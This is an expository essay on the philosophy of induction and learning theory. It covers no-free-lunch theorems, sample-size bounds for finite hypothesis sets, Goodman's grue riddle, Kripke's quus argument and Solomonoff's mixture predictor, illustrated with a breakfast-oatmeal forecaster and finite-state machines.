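A forecaster can also predict one half as a precaution, without believing anything about the sequence. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, describes a cautious method that always predicts the average of the possible values. Score a tasty bowl as 1 and a bad one as 0, and let the loss be the distance between forecast and outcome. The cautious forecaster then loses exactly 1/2 every morning in every possible world. This guarantee needs no hypothesis, but it means the forecaster keeps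 losing 1/2 even in a world where every bowl is tasty and the crudest learner would soon lose nothing.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Having a preference lets a learner answer, but the learner may be no better off on average. In a simpler case, the learner ignores the three features and predicts each morning's bowl from the earlier mornings alone, for three days. There are eight possible histories. A rule has to make a prediction in seven situations (before the first bowl, after each of two possible first bowls, and after each of four possible pairs), so there are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 rules. The table shows how many errors three of them make. All three predict a tasty bowl on the first morning. After that, one predicts the same result as the previous day, one predicts the opposite, and one keeps predicting "tasty". T stands for tasty and N for not tasty.

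| History | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday | Always tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Each column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the other 125 rules have the same distribution. A rule's prediction, together with whether it was right, determines what was in the bowl, so for any rule, each of the eight patterns of right and wrong guesses occurs in exactly one history. One pattern has an error rate of 0, three have 1/3, three have 2/3 and one has 1, so the average error rate is 1/2 for all 128 rules.

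In the 1990s, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved much more general results of this kind, which became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. His setting has a finite set of inputs, an unknown target function that labels them, and a training set of *m* labelled inputs. A learning algorithm is any procedure that turns the training set into a hypothesis about all the labels. Wolpert counts errors only on inputs outside the training set, because otherwise a learner could do well just by memorizing the labels it was given.

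*The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) states that the probability of an algorithm having a given off-training-set error on a target function, summed over all target functions, is the same for every algorithm. With two labels and every mistake counted equally, the average error is 1/2. This follows from the pairs in the version space, because any label an algorithm gives to an unseen input is correct for half of the remaining target functions.

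The theorem depends on how we measure loss. Schurz points out that it holds in this strong form only if each possible loss occurs for the same number of outcomes whatever the prediction, which is true when a prediction is either right or wrong. For forecasts between 0 and 1, with distance as the loss, a weaker version holds, since the losses on the two possible outcomes always add up to 1. With squared distance, even the weaker version fails. The average loss over the two outcomes is 1/2 for a forecast of 1 but only 1/4 for a forecast of 1/2, so if all sequences are equally probable, a forecaster who always predicts 1/2 does best.

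Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the theorem to cross-validation, which researchers often use to choose between learning algorithms. They hold back part of the data, train each algorithm on the rest and keep the one that does best on the part held back. The opposite procedure keeps the one that does worst. Both are fixed procedures for turning data into a hypothesis, so the theorem applies to both. Each procedure beats the other on equally many target functions, if we weight each win by its size. Wolpert admits that it is difficult to construct a function on which the opposite procedure wins, and that no scientist would use it, but he says nobody has written down the assumption that would justify preferring cross-validation.

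### What the average assumes

Wolpert said in the 1990s that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but there is disagreement about what this claim means. Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, describes the no-free-lunch theorem as a more radical version of Hume's scepticism, because it puts clever inductive methods on the same level as blind guessing. Hume did not claim that induction and its opposite are equally reliable.

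The first objection came quickly, from Rao and colleagues in a 1995 paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss. They showed that the result is trivial, because if each unseen instance is equally likely to have either label, any guess about it has an even chance of being wrong. Learning is impossible in such a world, which they called a uniformly random universe, so it is hardly surprising that no learner does better than another there. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) raises the same objection, that under the uniform distribution the training data provide no evidence about the remaining labels.

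Wolpert replies that his theorems don't assume that the world is like this. The uniform average is a tool for comparing algorithms, and anyone who believes that the true distribution is not uniform still has to say which distribution it is. This is a good reply, because the common claim that the world has structure is not enough to justify induction. Suppose that only two histories ever occur, TNT and NTN, with equal probability. That distribution is far from uniform, but the table shows that predicting the opposite of yesterday makes half an error on average, while predicting the same as yesterday makes two and a half.

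He adds that the result still holds if we average over all possible distributions instead of over target functions. An algorithm that is better than another for some distributions is correspondingly worse for the rest. Schurz answers that this applies the uniform assumption again, this time to distributions. He is clearly right in the oatmeal example, because if we average all possible probability distributions over the eight histories with equal weight, each history gets probability 1/8 by symmetry.

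The result changes if we average only over distributions in which each morning has the same chance *p* of a tasty bowl, independently of the others, and weight all values of *p* equally. TTT then has probability 1/4 instead of 1/8, and after two tasty bowls the probability of a third is 3/4. Both averages treat "all the possibilities" alike, but only the second allows learning from past bowls. Wolpert took Schurz to be recommending the second kind of average, which is uniform over frequencies, and objected that statistical physics contradicts it. Schurz denies having recommended any particular distribution. He thinks Wolpert confuses a prior in the philosopher's sense, a reasonable degree of belief before any evidence, with the true frequencies of different states of the world.

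Wolpert wrote in 1996 that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the true distribution suits it. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, even his critics largely accepted this and looked for evidence that the world is regular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should have asked Wolpert to defend his own distribution, or to explain what it means to assign a probability to a whole learning situation. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, few philosophers or statisticians now think that ignorance requires a uniform distribution. Treating them as objective chances requires an account of the process that produces them.

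Sterkenburg and Grünwald have the stronger argument, because counting histories gives no evidence of how often each will occur. But their objection only removes a reason for thinking that induction is no better than its opposite, without giving a reason to think it is better. In 1992, Wolpert had made a more careful claim, that we can't rule out a completely random universe by reasoning alone. That claim doesn't depend on an average, and it is the first half of Hume's dilemma.

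### No rule for every world

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a weaker statement that the dispute does not affect. For any rule that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such rule does well. In the oatmeal table, the rule that repeats yesterday's result is wrong every day on NTN, and one of the other 127 rules is right every day.

A textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, proves a version of this for larger problems. Suppose a learner's sample contains at most half of all possible instances, and every instance is equally likely to come up in the test. Then at least half of the test will consist of instances the learner has not seen. Averaged over all labellings, it gets half of those wrong, so its average error over the whole domain is at least 1/4. Its error must therefore be at least 1/4 on some particular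 labelling, since an average can't exceed every number in it. Another learner that always outputs that labelling makes no errors on it. The proof averages uniformly over labellings only to show that a bad one exists, and doesn't assume that they are equally probable.

Whether the statement holds depends on which situations are possible. If the world contained only conjunctions, a single rule could succeed in every situation. But the statement holds for the usual problems in machine learning, and Gordon Belot has proved related results for predictors of endless sequences. The statement sharpens Mitchell's conclusion by showing that a rule's bias excludes some patterns that another rule would have learned.

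Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this matters less in practice than people suppose. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. If we draw a string at random, the probability that a program could shorten it by 20 bits or more is at most 2<sup>−19</sup>, or about one in half a million. To test real data, Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables of data and collections of photographs, then used each network to compress the labels. The compressed labels, together with the network and the code for reading it, were usually much shorter than the original labels, which would almost never happen if the labels had been chosen by tossing coins.

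Goldblum and colleagues also found that networks designed for one kind of data work on others. They rearranged tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into small images and gave them to convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs. The networks still preferred the correct labels to random ones. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and so did untrained language models with random weights. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of problems, and that engineers don't need a different bias for each.

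That is good evidence against the random universe, at least for the problems people have so far chosen to collect data on. It bears less on Hume's question, because expecting the next data set to be compressible like the past ones is itself an induction. Compressibility also leaves many hypotheses open. "Tasty every morning" and "tasty for the first thousand mornings and bad from then on" both have very short programs, and after a thousand tasty mornings both fit the data perfectly.

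One could choose the shorter program, but program length depends on the programming language. *The Relativity of Induction* proves that any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data can be put in any order of length by choosing a suitable language. Changing languages alters the length of a description by at most a fixed amount, so the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate indefinitely, but a learner that has to make a prediction about tomorrow's bowl may not have enough data yet. Wolpert similarly objects that using program length against his theorems simply assumes a distribution in which short programs are more probable.

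### What a restricted set of hypotheses buys

If every rule that learns from data alone has a bias, one response is to make the bias explicit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest treating many standard algorithms as procedures with two inputs, a data set and a model, where the model is a set of hypotheses that the user chooses. For example, empirical risk minimisation picks whichever hypothesis in the set makes the fewest errors on the data. The procedure favours no hypothesis until the user supplies a set. Whether it then uses that set well is a question with a mathematical answer. A positive answer is a model-relative justification, which is a reason to prefer the method given the assumed hypotheses, without claiming that they include the truth.

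The simplest result of this kind assumes that the set *H* is finite and contains the true hypothesis, and that the examples are independent draws from one probability distribution. The learner picks any hypothesis that fits all *n* examples. Call a hypothesis bad if it would be wrong on more than a fraction ε of new draws. A bad hypothesis fits a single example with probability less than 1 − ε, and fits all *n* with probability less than (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−ε*n*</sup>. There are at most |*H*| bad hypotheses, where |*H*| is the size of the set, so the probability that any of them survives is below |*H*|e<sup>−ε*n*</sup>. To keep this below δ, it is enough that

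*n* ≥ (1/ε) ln(|*H*|/δ).

Suppose we can write each hypothesis in 100 bits, so |*H*| = 2<sup>100</sup>, and we want an error of at most 5 per cent with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Then ln(2<sup>100</sup>/0.05) is about 72.31, and dividing by 0.05 and rounding up gives 1,447 examples, which is enough to choose among more than 10<sup>30</sup> hypotheses. Each further bit doubles the number of hypotheses but adds only about 14 examples.

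The formula also shows why Mitchell's unbiased learner cannot generalize. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.1 trillion kinds of instance. If *H* contains every way of labelling them, each hypothesis takes 1.1 trillion bits to write down, and the formula gives a sample size of about 15 trillion examples, which is many more than the number of kinds.

A learner that has to record its conclusion in 100 bits can reach at most 2<sup>100</sup> conclusions, so its limited memory guarantees that *H* is small. The bound also assumes that *H* contains the truth, which limited memory doesn't guarantee, but we can drop that assumption if we collect more data. According to a standard bound that Goldblum and colleagues use, about 14,500 examples are enough to ensure, again with a probability of at least 95 per cent, that no 100-bit hypothesis has a true error more than five percentage points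 above its error on the sample. That is ten times as many examples for a weaker guarantee. If every hypothesis in *H* is useless, the learner will probably discover this from its errors on the sample, but it will have no better hypothesis to use.

Finiteness helps in this way only if someone fixes the 2<sup>100</sup> hypotheses before seeing the data. Someone who chooses the code afterwards can, whatever the sample, give a 100-bit name to a hypothesis that fits it.

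Results like these separate sensible methods from absurd ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare empirical risk minimisation with a method that picks the hypothesis with the *most* errors on the sample. The expected error of the first is within √(ln |*H*|/(2*n*)) of that of the best hypothesis in the set, while the expected error of the second is within the same distance of that of the worst. This seems to contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, under which both methods have an average error of 1/2. Wolpert attributes the discrepancy partly to learning theorists counting errors on all instances, including those in the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that including them rarely makes a difference. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million examples, the error rates with and without the training instances differ on average by less than one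 part in a million.

They explain that if all labellings are equally probable, both the best and the worst hypotheses in any set of reasonable size will almost certainly be wrong about half the time. The guarantee that a learner will come close to the best hypothesis therefore still holds in a random universe, but it is useless there.

A user who is unsure which set to choose can use cross-validation. In its simplest form, where one half of *n* examples trains *m* candidate algorithms and the other half tests them, the expected error is at most √(ln *m*/*n*) above that of the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the difference is less than three percentage points. But someone still has to draw up the list of candidates. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable, because any procedure for deciding whether a framework is adequate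 is itself a framework, whose adequacy is also in question. For deep neural networks, it is often unclear what the model is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that separating method from model is much more contentious there, which makes it harder to say what a justification would be relative to.

### Where Hume's sceptic would object

A sceptic who follows Hume can accept the algebra in these proofs and still object to their assumptions, above all the premise that the examples and all future cases are independent draws from one distribution. If the cook changes supplier after the 1,447th bowl, the bound no longer applies to what the learner eats next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the guarantees rest on this premise, or a slightly weaker one, and that the method's reliance on past success is provably good only because of it. Mitchell later stated a similar assumption, that a hypothesis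 that does well on a large enough set of examples will also do well on unobserved ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes that this assumption is closely related to Hume's principle of the uniformity of nature.

The sceptic would also reject the premise that *H* contains the truth. The bound for 14,500 examples answers this objection by dropping the premise, but it still assumes that the larger sample comes from the same distribution as the future cases.

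Even if he granted both premises, he could question the step from the theorem to the learner's own case. With the truth held fixed, the theorem guarantees that at most 5 per cent of the samples that might have come up would mislead the learner. But the learner has only one sample, and needs the probability that its chosen hypothesis is a good one. Wolpert insists that these are different probabilities, and that getting from the first to the second requires a prior distribution over possible truths. Many statisticians would reply that a method that seldom misleads is worth using anyway. Their reply gives a reason to prefer the method if the premises are true, and a model-relative justification is meant to give no more than that.

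Some philosophers think the sceptic's demand for a general principle of uniformity is a mistake. Elliott Sober, whose argument Sterkenburg and Grünwald summarise, accuses Hume of a fallacy about quantifiers. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everybody has a mother but no one person is everybody's mother. On this view, which has something in common with John Norton's material theory of induction, the prediction about oatmeal relies on local facts about oats and cooks. We can examine these facts one at a time without defending the uniformity of nature as a whole.

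Sober acknowledges that the local assumptions need support too. The user may have good evidence that the kitchen has bought from the same mill for ten years, but concluding that tomorrow's sack will also come from there is another induction with its own assumptions. This turns Hume's circle into a regress. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the regress soon leads to assumptions that nobody reached by machine learning, and that justifying these is Hume's original problem.

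## A learner that has seen only green emeralds

Somebody had to choose the three features the oatmeal learner used to describe its bowls. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that such a choice can determine which prediction the evidence supports, even when every observation is accurate.

### Green and grue

Some generalisations gain support from their instances and others do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives two of Goodman's examples. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are. Both claims have the same grammatical form, so grammar can't explain the difference.

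Goodman made the problem harder by inventing the word "grue". It applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If the date is 1 January 2040 and every emerald examined so far has been green, then every one of them has also been grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for any emerald first examined in 2040. The second requires every emerald not examined before 2040 to be blue, but it doesn't require any emerald to change colour.

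Collecting more emeralds before the date does not help the learner choose between the hypotheses. Under both, each new emerald has probability one of being green, so by Bayes's rule the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Someone who begins by thinking "green" a million times more probable than "grue" will still think so after ten thousand emeralds, and someone who begins with the opposite odds will keep those.

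A natural objection is that the definition of "grue" mentions a date. In 1947 Rudolf Carnap suggested that we can safely generalise with purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions refer to no particular time or place. Goodman replied with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before 2040 if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. Someone who had learned "grue" and "bleen" first would need to mention a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2040, and otherwise bleen".

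In *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Speaks (2006) considers three possible faults in "grue": its reference to a time, the way we define it, and the unnaturalness of the property it stands for. The first two depend on which language we start from, and the third needs an account of what makes a property natural.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's solution relies on the history of our predictions. People have made many predictions with the word "green" and almost none with "grue", so "green" is much better *entrenched*. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. We may project a hypothesis (extend it to new cases) if it has some support, has no known counterexamples, still has unexamined cases, and overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it. If neither of two rivals is better entrenched, we may project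 neither.

This describes how we choose predicates but gives no reason to expect the choice to succeed. Goodman thought it unreasonable to ask for one. We justify a deductive inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and in his view we accept the rules because they fit the inferences we are willing to make. When a rule and an inference conflict, we revise whichever we trust less. He thought inductive rules needed only the same kind of adjustment, and he dismissed Hume's demand for further justification as a pseudo-problem.

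But a community that had always made its predictions with "grue" could follow Goodman's procedure and expect blue emeralds in 2040. In *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Dorst (2014) discusses the complaint that the history of a word's use is too accidental to determine which inductions are good. New scientific terms have little history, although Goodman allowed them to inherit some entrenchment from older, related terms. A newly built eight-state machine has even less to draw on, because it has no language and has never made a prediction.

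The historical record also doesn't clearly show that people have projected green and not grue. Everyone who has ever used the word "green" did so before 2040. To count these uses as projections of green, we must already know how the speakers would have applied the word to emeralds first examined later.

### Natural kinds and the ugly duckling

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, explained our preference for green by an innate ability to sort things into kinds. Two green emeralds look more alike to us than a green one and a blue one, even if the second pair are both grue, and we expect similar things to behave similarly. Quine calls this sense of similarity "one of man's animal endowments" and presumes that natural selection produced it (quoted in Evolving Thoughts, *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). He adds that it changes as a person grows up and that science eventually replaces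 it with its own standards. For example, a child may group whales with fish, while a zoologist groups them with cows.

Unlike entrenchment, this account covers creatures without language, and it extends easily to a machine with a built-in sensor. But it is hard to say what a natural kind is. Goodman had already found a difficulty with definitions such as "a group of things that all resemble each other". Suppose one object is green and black, another black and red, and a third red and green. Any two share a colour, but no colour belongs to all three, and nobody would call them a kind.

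In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) denies that there is any class worth calling the natural kinds. He agrees with Goodman that there are only *relevant* kinds, which people have inherited or devised for some purpose. He thinks "natural" is an odd word for types of machinery or musical works, and that it wrongly suggests some categories have absolute priority. If Hacking is right, Quine has still explained why people expect green emeralds, but he can't add that their way of sorting emeralds matches natural kinds.

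In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe expressed a deeper problem with similarity as a theorem. Suppose there are four emeralds, one green and one blue first examined before the date, and one green and one blue first examined later. If every subset of the four counts as a property, which an emerald has when it belongs to that subset, there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 properties. "Green" is the subset containing the two green emeralds, and "grue" is the subset containing the early green emerald and the late blue one.

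Any two of these emeralds share four properties, because a subset that contains both can include or leave out each of the other two. The early green emerald therefore shares four properties with the late green one and four with the late blue one. With *n* objects, any two share 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> properties. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count the duckling and a swan are as similar as any two swans. Sterkenburg and Grünwald list the theorem as a precursor of the no-free-lunch results, which similarly treat all possible labellings equally.

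Things can be more or less similar only if some properties count for more than others. If only "green", "blue", "early" and "late" count, the early green emerald shares one property with the late green one and none with the late blue one. If "grue" and "bleen" replace "green" and "blue", the early green emerald shares a property with the late blue one instead.

A learner with limited memory cannot use every subset of the things it might observe as a property. It must give nearly all of these subsets no weight. Limited memory therefore guarantees that the learner weights properties unequally, and it might also lead the learner to favour green over grue.

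### The memory that grue requires

Suppose an eight-state predictor examines one new emerald a day, and its sensor reports either "green" or "blue". If the date in the definition of grue is *T* days away, a predictor that follows the grue hypothesis must predict green for *T* days and blue after that. A machine without an outside clock needs at least *T* + 1 states to do this.

The proof follows the periodicity proof, applied to a single switch. If the machine were in the same state before two of its first *T* + 1 predictions, it would have the same number of green predictions left from both points, but it should have fewer left from the later one. The machine therefore needs at least *T* + 1 states, and that many are enough if it moves through them one by one and stays in the last.

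The latest an eight-state machine can switch is therefore after seven days. An observer who knows only the number of states can be sure of this. A machine that always predicts green needs just one state.

A very small memory rules out some grue hypotheses, but the memory needed grows slowly as the switching date gets later. A date a hundred years away, or 36,525 days, requires 36,526 states, which fit in 16 bits. A device with 125 bytes of memory could wait 2<sup>1,000</sup> − 1 days before switching. For any ordinary computer, then, the memory limit excludes almost no date that anyone would think of.

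Limiting the machine's memory does not limit what colour future emeralds can be. If they turn out to be blue from 2040, a one-state machine that always predicts green will be wrong every day from then on. A two-state machine that predicts the last colour it saw would be wrong only once, on 1 January 2040, when it would still predict green.

The machine doesn't need even this small amount of extra memory if it can see the date. Suppose it can read a display that shows 0 until the end of 2039 and 1 afterwards. It can then predict green when the display shows 0 and blue when it shows 1, without remembering anything, because a calendar outside the machine does the counting. Many real learners have something similar, such as the timestamps in a database or the length of the day for a migrating bird.

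The sensor matters even more. Suppose an engineer replaces it with one that reports "grue" or "bleen", and connects "grue" to the input that used to carry "green". A one-state machine that always predicts the first symbol now predicts that every emerald will be grue. To predict that every emerald will be green, a machine would need *T* + 1 states, because it would have to predict "grue" for *T* days and "bleen" ever after. Changing the sensor has swapped the number of states the two hypotheses require, without changing the machine's memory or transition table.

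### A sensor for grue

One might reply that the engineer has put a clock in the new sensor. A green sensor needs only a filter and a light meter, whereas a grue sensor seems to need those parts and a way of telling the time. If so, a device that predicts grue is still more complex overall, and exchanging the sensors only moved the extra complexity to a different part of the device.

Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein defended a similar asymmetry in 1960, using an imaginary Mr Grue who speaks the language of "grue" and "bleen". We can recognise a green thing without knowing the date, and a patch of green paint can represent the colour at any time. Barker and Achinstein argued that Mr Grue could not do the same with grue, because the right paint would depend on whether the date in grue's definition had passed.

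Goodman replied in print the same year. He argued, in effect, that their test assumes our own standard for whether a sample has stayed the same. By Mr Grue's standard, paint stays the same if it stays grue, so he would say that our green paint changes from grue to bleen on the date.

Shirley, in *An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle*, objects that Barker and Achinstein misread the definition, which makes their argument irrelevant. On Goodman's wording, a green emerald that somebody examined in 2030 is grue permanently, even if it still looks green in 2050. In their version, whether a thing is grue depends on its colour at the time of looking. Goodman accepted that version in his reply, and the two versions give the same results for a machine that sees each emerald only once. If the machine could see an emerald again, a sensor for grue under the original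 definition would need both a clock and a record of which emeralds somebody had examined before the date.

Finding a clock in only one of the two sensors would reveal a real difference between them, but it would not settle the riddle. Predicting that the sensor without a clock will still respond to green things in 2040 requires predicting how filters and light meters will behave, and everything known about them so far also fits a law that changes on the date. Barker and Achinstein's argument works if we may generalise about sensors in the usual way, but that is an induction of the kind Hume questioned. *What is the New Riddle of Induction?*, a student essay that accepts the asymmetry, concludes that Goodman's riddle is fundamentally Hume's old problem.

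*The New Riddle of Induction*, a post on an internet forum, proposes more cautiously that there is a neutral perspective on colour, and that an agent who can't be certain of having it can still consider this much more probable than the alternatives. But green emeralds seen before the date don't change the odds between green and grue, so the agent must get this confidence from somewhere else.

### Sums that nobody can do

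So far we have assumed that each machine follows its transition table forever, but no real machine does. This makes it harder still to say which hypothesis a finite system has. Saul Kripke (1982) raised the same difficulty for arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*.

Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. He defines a function called "quus", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. When asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125. Her past answers fit both functions, so a sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant plus all along and not quus.

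She might say that she was always disposed to answer 125, even though nobody had asked. This rules out quus, but Kripke points out that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Another deviant function therefore agrees with addition on every sum she could attempt and differs from it on longer ones, so every answer she has given or would give fits both functions.

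The same is true of the emerald predictor. A one-state table that always predicts green has "green forever" as its continuation. Suppose the machine built from this table wears out after a million predictions. Everything it does fits both "green forever" and "green a million times, then blue". The rule that a machine needs *T* + 1 states to predict a switch after *T* steps does not exclude the second hypothesis, because this machine wears out before it would have to predict blue.

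An adder that stores its results in eight bits can represent the numbers from 0 to 255. When it adds 200 and 100, it typically drops the extra bit and outputs 44. We can say that it is adding and makes mistakes with large totals, or that it is performing addition modulo 256 without mistakes. Both descriptions fit the same circuit. Kripke made the related point that we can't identify a malfunction in any machine without first deciding what the machine is meant to compute.

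One response to the finitude objection is to idealise the dispositions and ask what the person would answer with unlimited time and memory, or what the predictor would do if its parts never wore out. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would say. If we stipulate that she would carry out her original intention, we assume the fact we were trying to explain. Jerry Fodor answered in 1990, in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays*, that science relies on such idealisations all the time. Physicists accept the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if molecules met its conditions.

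Fodor's reply seems right for some mechanisms. A mechanical adding machine has a row of similar columns that each add two digits and pass on a carry. We know what it means to give the machine more columns of the same kind, and the larger machine would still add. A device that looked up each sum in a printed table has no such natural extension, because nothing in the table determines what the next page should contain. But even with the adding machine, we have to decide what to enlarge and what to keep the same. The physical facts about the existing columns don't include that decision, and "of the same kind" could refer to a kind like grue.

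Another response is to choose the simplest function that fits everything the system is disposed to do. Addition is easier to describe than addition with an exception for numbers above some enormous limit. Kripke objected that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, whereas his sceptic denies that there is any fact about what the person meant. We could avoid this objection by defining a system's hypothesis as the simplest one that fits, but we would then have to choose a language in which to measure simplicity. *The Relativity of Induction* proves that no general description language is simplest in itself. Whichever language we take as our standard comes out simplest, because using any other requires extra instructions to translate it into the standard. The choice of a universal machine in theories of prediction raises the same difficulty.

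David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, offered a way to fix the language. He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that this makes them better candidates for what our words and thoughts are about. He expected physics to identify the perfectly natural properties. The more simply we can define another property from these, the more natural it is. A full physical definition of "green" would be long and untidy, but a definition of "grue" would have to include all of it, along with a definition of "blue" and a date. By the same standard, plus is more natural than quus.

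Lewis's proposal would give a definite answer in most cases, but it adds an objective ranking of properties to the facts about what the system does. We couldn't discover this ranking by examining the predictor, and someone who shares Hacking's doubts will not believe in it. Even if the ranking exists, it would settle only that the predictor's hypothesis is about green, and the emeralds it hasn't seen could still be blue.

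### Cases within reach and beyond it

If a machine will still be running on a certain date, there is a definite answer, given its sensor, about what its hypothesis is for that date. Suppose two machines each have 16 bits of memory and have predicted green every day since 2030. One has a counter that will make it predict blue from 1 January 2040, and the other has no counter. Their predictions are the same until 2040, but they already have different hypotheses, and an engineer can tell which is which by reading their transition tables.

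The physical facts fit many hypotheses about cases beyond the machine's reach, and these hypotheses all agree on everything the machine will ever predict. This matters less than it may seem, because a learner's inductive hypothesis doesn't cover cases that the learner will never treat in any way. A predictor that wears out after a million emeralds is committed to those million being green, and all the hypotheses agree about that. Saying that it is committed to "green forever" adds an idealisation, a language or a ranking of properties, which may be reasonable but comes from us rather than from the machine.

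The family can shrink if someone enables the machine to make more predictions. If an engineer copies the worn-out predictor's table into a more durable device, the new device will predict green for the next million emeralds too. She could instead add a counter that makes the new device predict blue for those later emeralds. Either device would agree with every prediction the old one made.

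## Predictors meant to succeed whatever the pattern

A learner that is unsure whether emeralds are green or grue could keep both hypotheses and give each some weight. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed doing this with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, so that the learner would not rule out any pattern a program can produce. Schurz instead proposes a learner that imitates whichever available prediction methods have done best so far. Both proposals aim to avoid assuming that the world is of one particular kind.

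### A mixture of all computable hypotheses

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, introduces the idea with a simple mixture. A hypothesis assigns a probability to every finite sequence of bits, and it is computable if some program can calculate those probabilities. Every program is a finite text, so the computable hypotheses form a list. We can give the first hypothesis on the list a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. The mixture's probability for a sequence *x* is the weighted average

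*M*(*x*) = *w*(1)*P*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *w*(2)*P*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + …

After observing the bits *x*, the predictor assigns probability *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*) to the next bit being 1, where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1. Hypotheses that gave the observed bits higher probabilities have more influence on the next forecast, as Bayes's rule requires.

Suppose the bits follow a computable pattern, such as 010101… or the binary digits of π. Some hypothesis on the list gives that sequence probability one, so the mixture's probability for the observed bits never falls below that hypothesis's weight, *w*. This probability is also the product of the probabilities the mixture gave to each correct bit. If the hypothesis is the hundredth on the list, *w* is 2<sup>−100</sup>, and the mixture can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because each such forecast at least halves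 the product. The same reasoning gives a finite limit for any other level below one, so the mixture's probability for the correct bit tends to one. If the bits come from a random source with computable probabilities, the forecasts converge on those probabilities with probability one.

The mixture still favors some hypotheses over others, because its weights add up to at most one. No more than 1,000 hypotheses can have weights of 1/1,000 or above, and the learner must treat all the others as less likely. The mixture also assumes that the source is computable, but there are far more infinite sequences than programs to compute them. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knew, was not subject to statisticians' computability restrictions.

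### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no method can both learn every computable pattern and be computable itself. He was criticizing Carnap's inductive logic, but the argument applies to any predictor.

For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it never converges. A program can build the sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far, comparing the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1, and choosing a bit whose probability is at most one half. The predictor therefore never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so it cannot converge on the sequence. If a program can only approximate the predictor's probabilities, the proof still works with a slightly higher limit, such as 0.6.

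The resulting sequence can be very simple. For example, one forecaster gives 1 a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* ones in *n* bits. If we choose 1 whenever the probabilities of 0 and 1 are equal, the construction produces 101010…, a pattern most people would quickly notice.

Solomonoff's mixture learns every computable pattern, so no program can calculate it. Compiling the mixture's list of programs would require leaving out those that run forever without giving an answer, and no program can identify all of them. Any learner that we can run as a program therefore misses some computable pattern, however much memory it has.

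### Programs that may never answer

Solomonoff also proposed methods that keep the programs that may get stuck, and the mathematician Leonid Levin made this approach rigorous around 1970. When a program reads coin tosses as input, its output has some probability of beginning with *x*. If the output can stop at *x*, the probabilities of *x*0 and *x*1 may add up to less than the probability of *x*. Such an assignment of probabilities is called a semi-measure. It is semi-computable if a program can produce rising estimates that approach each probability, even if we never know how close they are.

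This wider class seems to avoid Putnam's argument. A program can list all the semi-computable semi-measures, and their mixture is semi-computable, so the mixture belongs to the class it covers.

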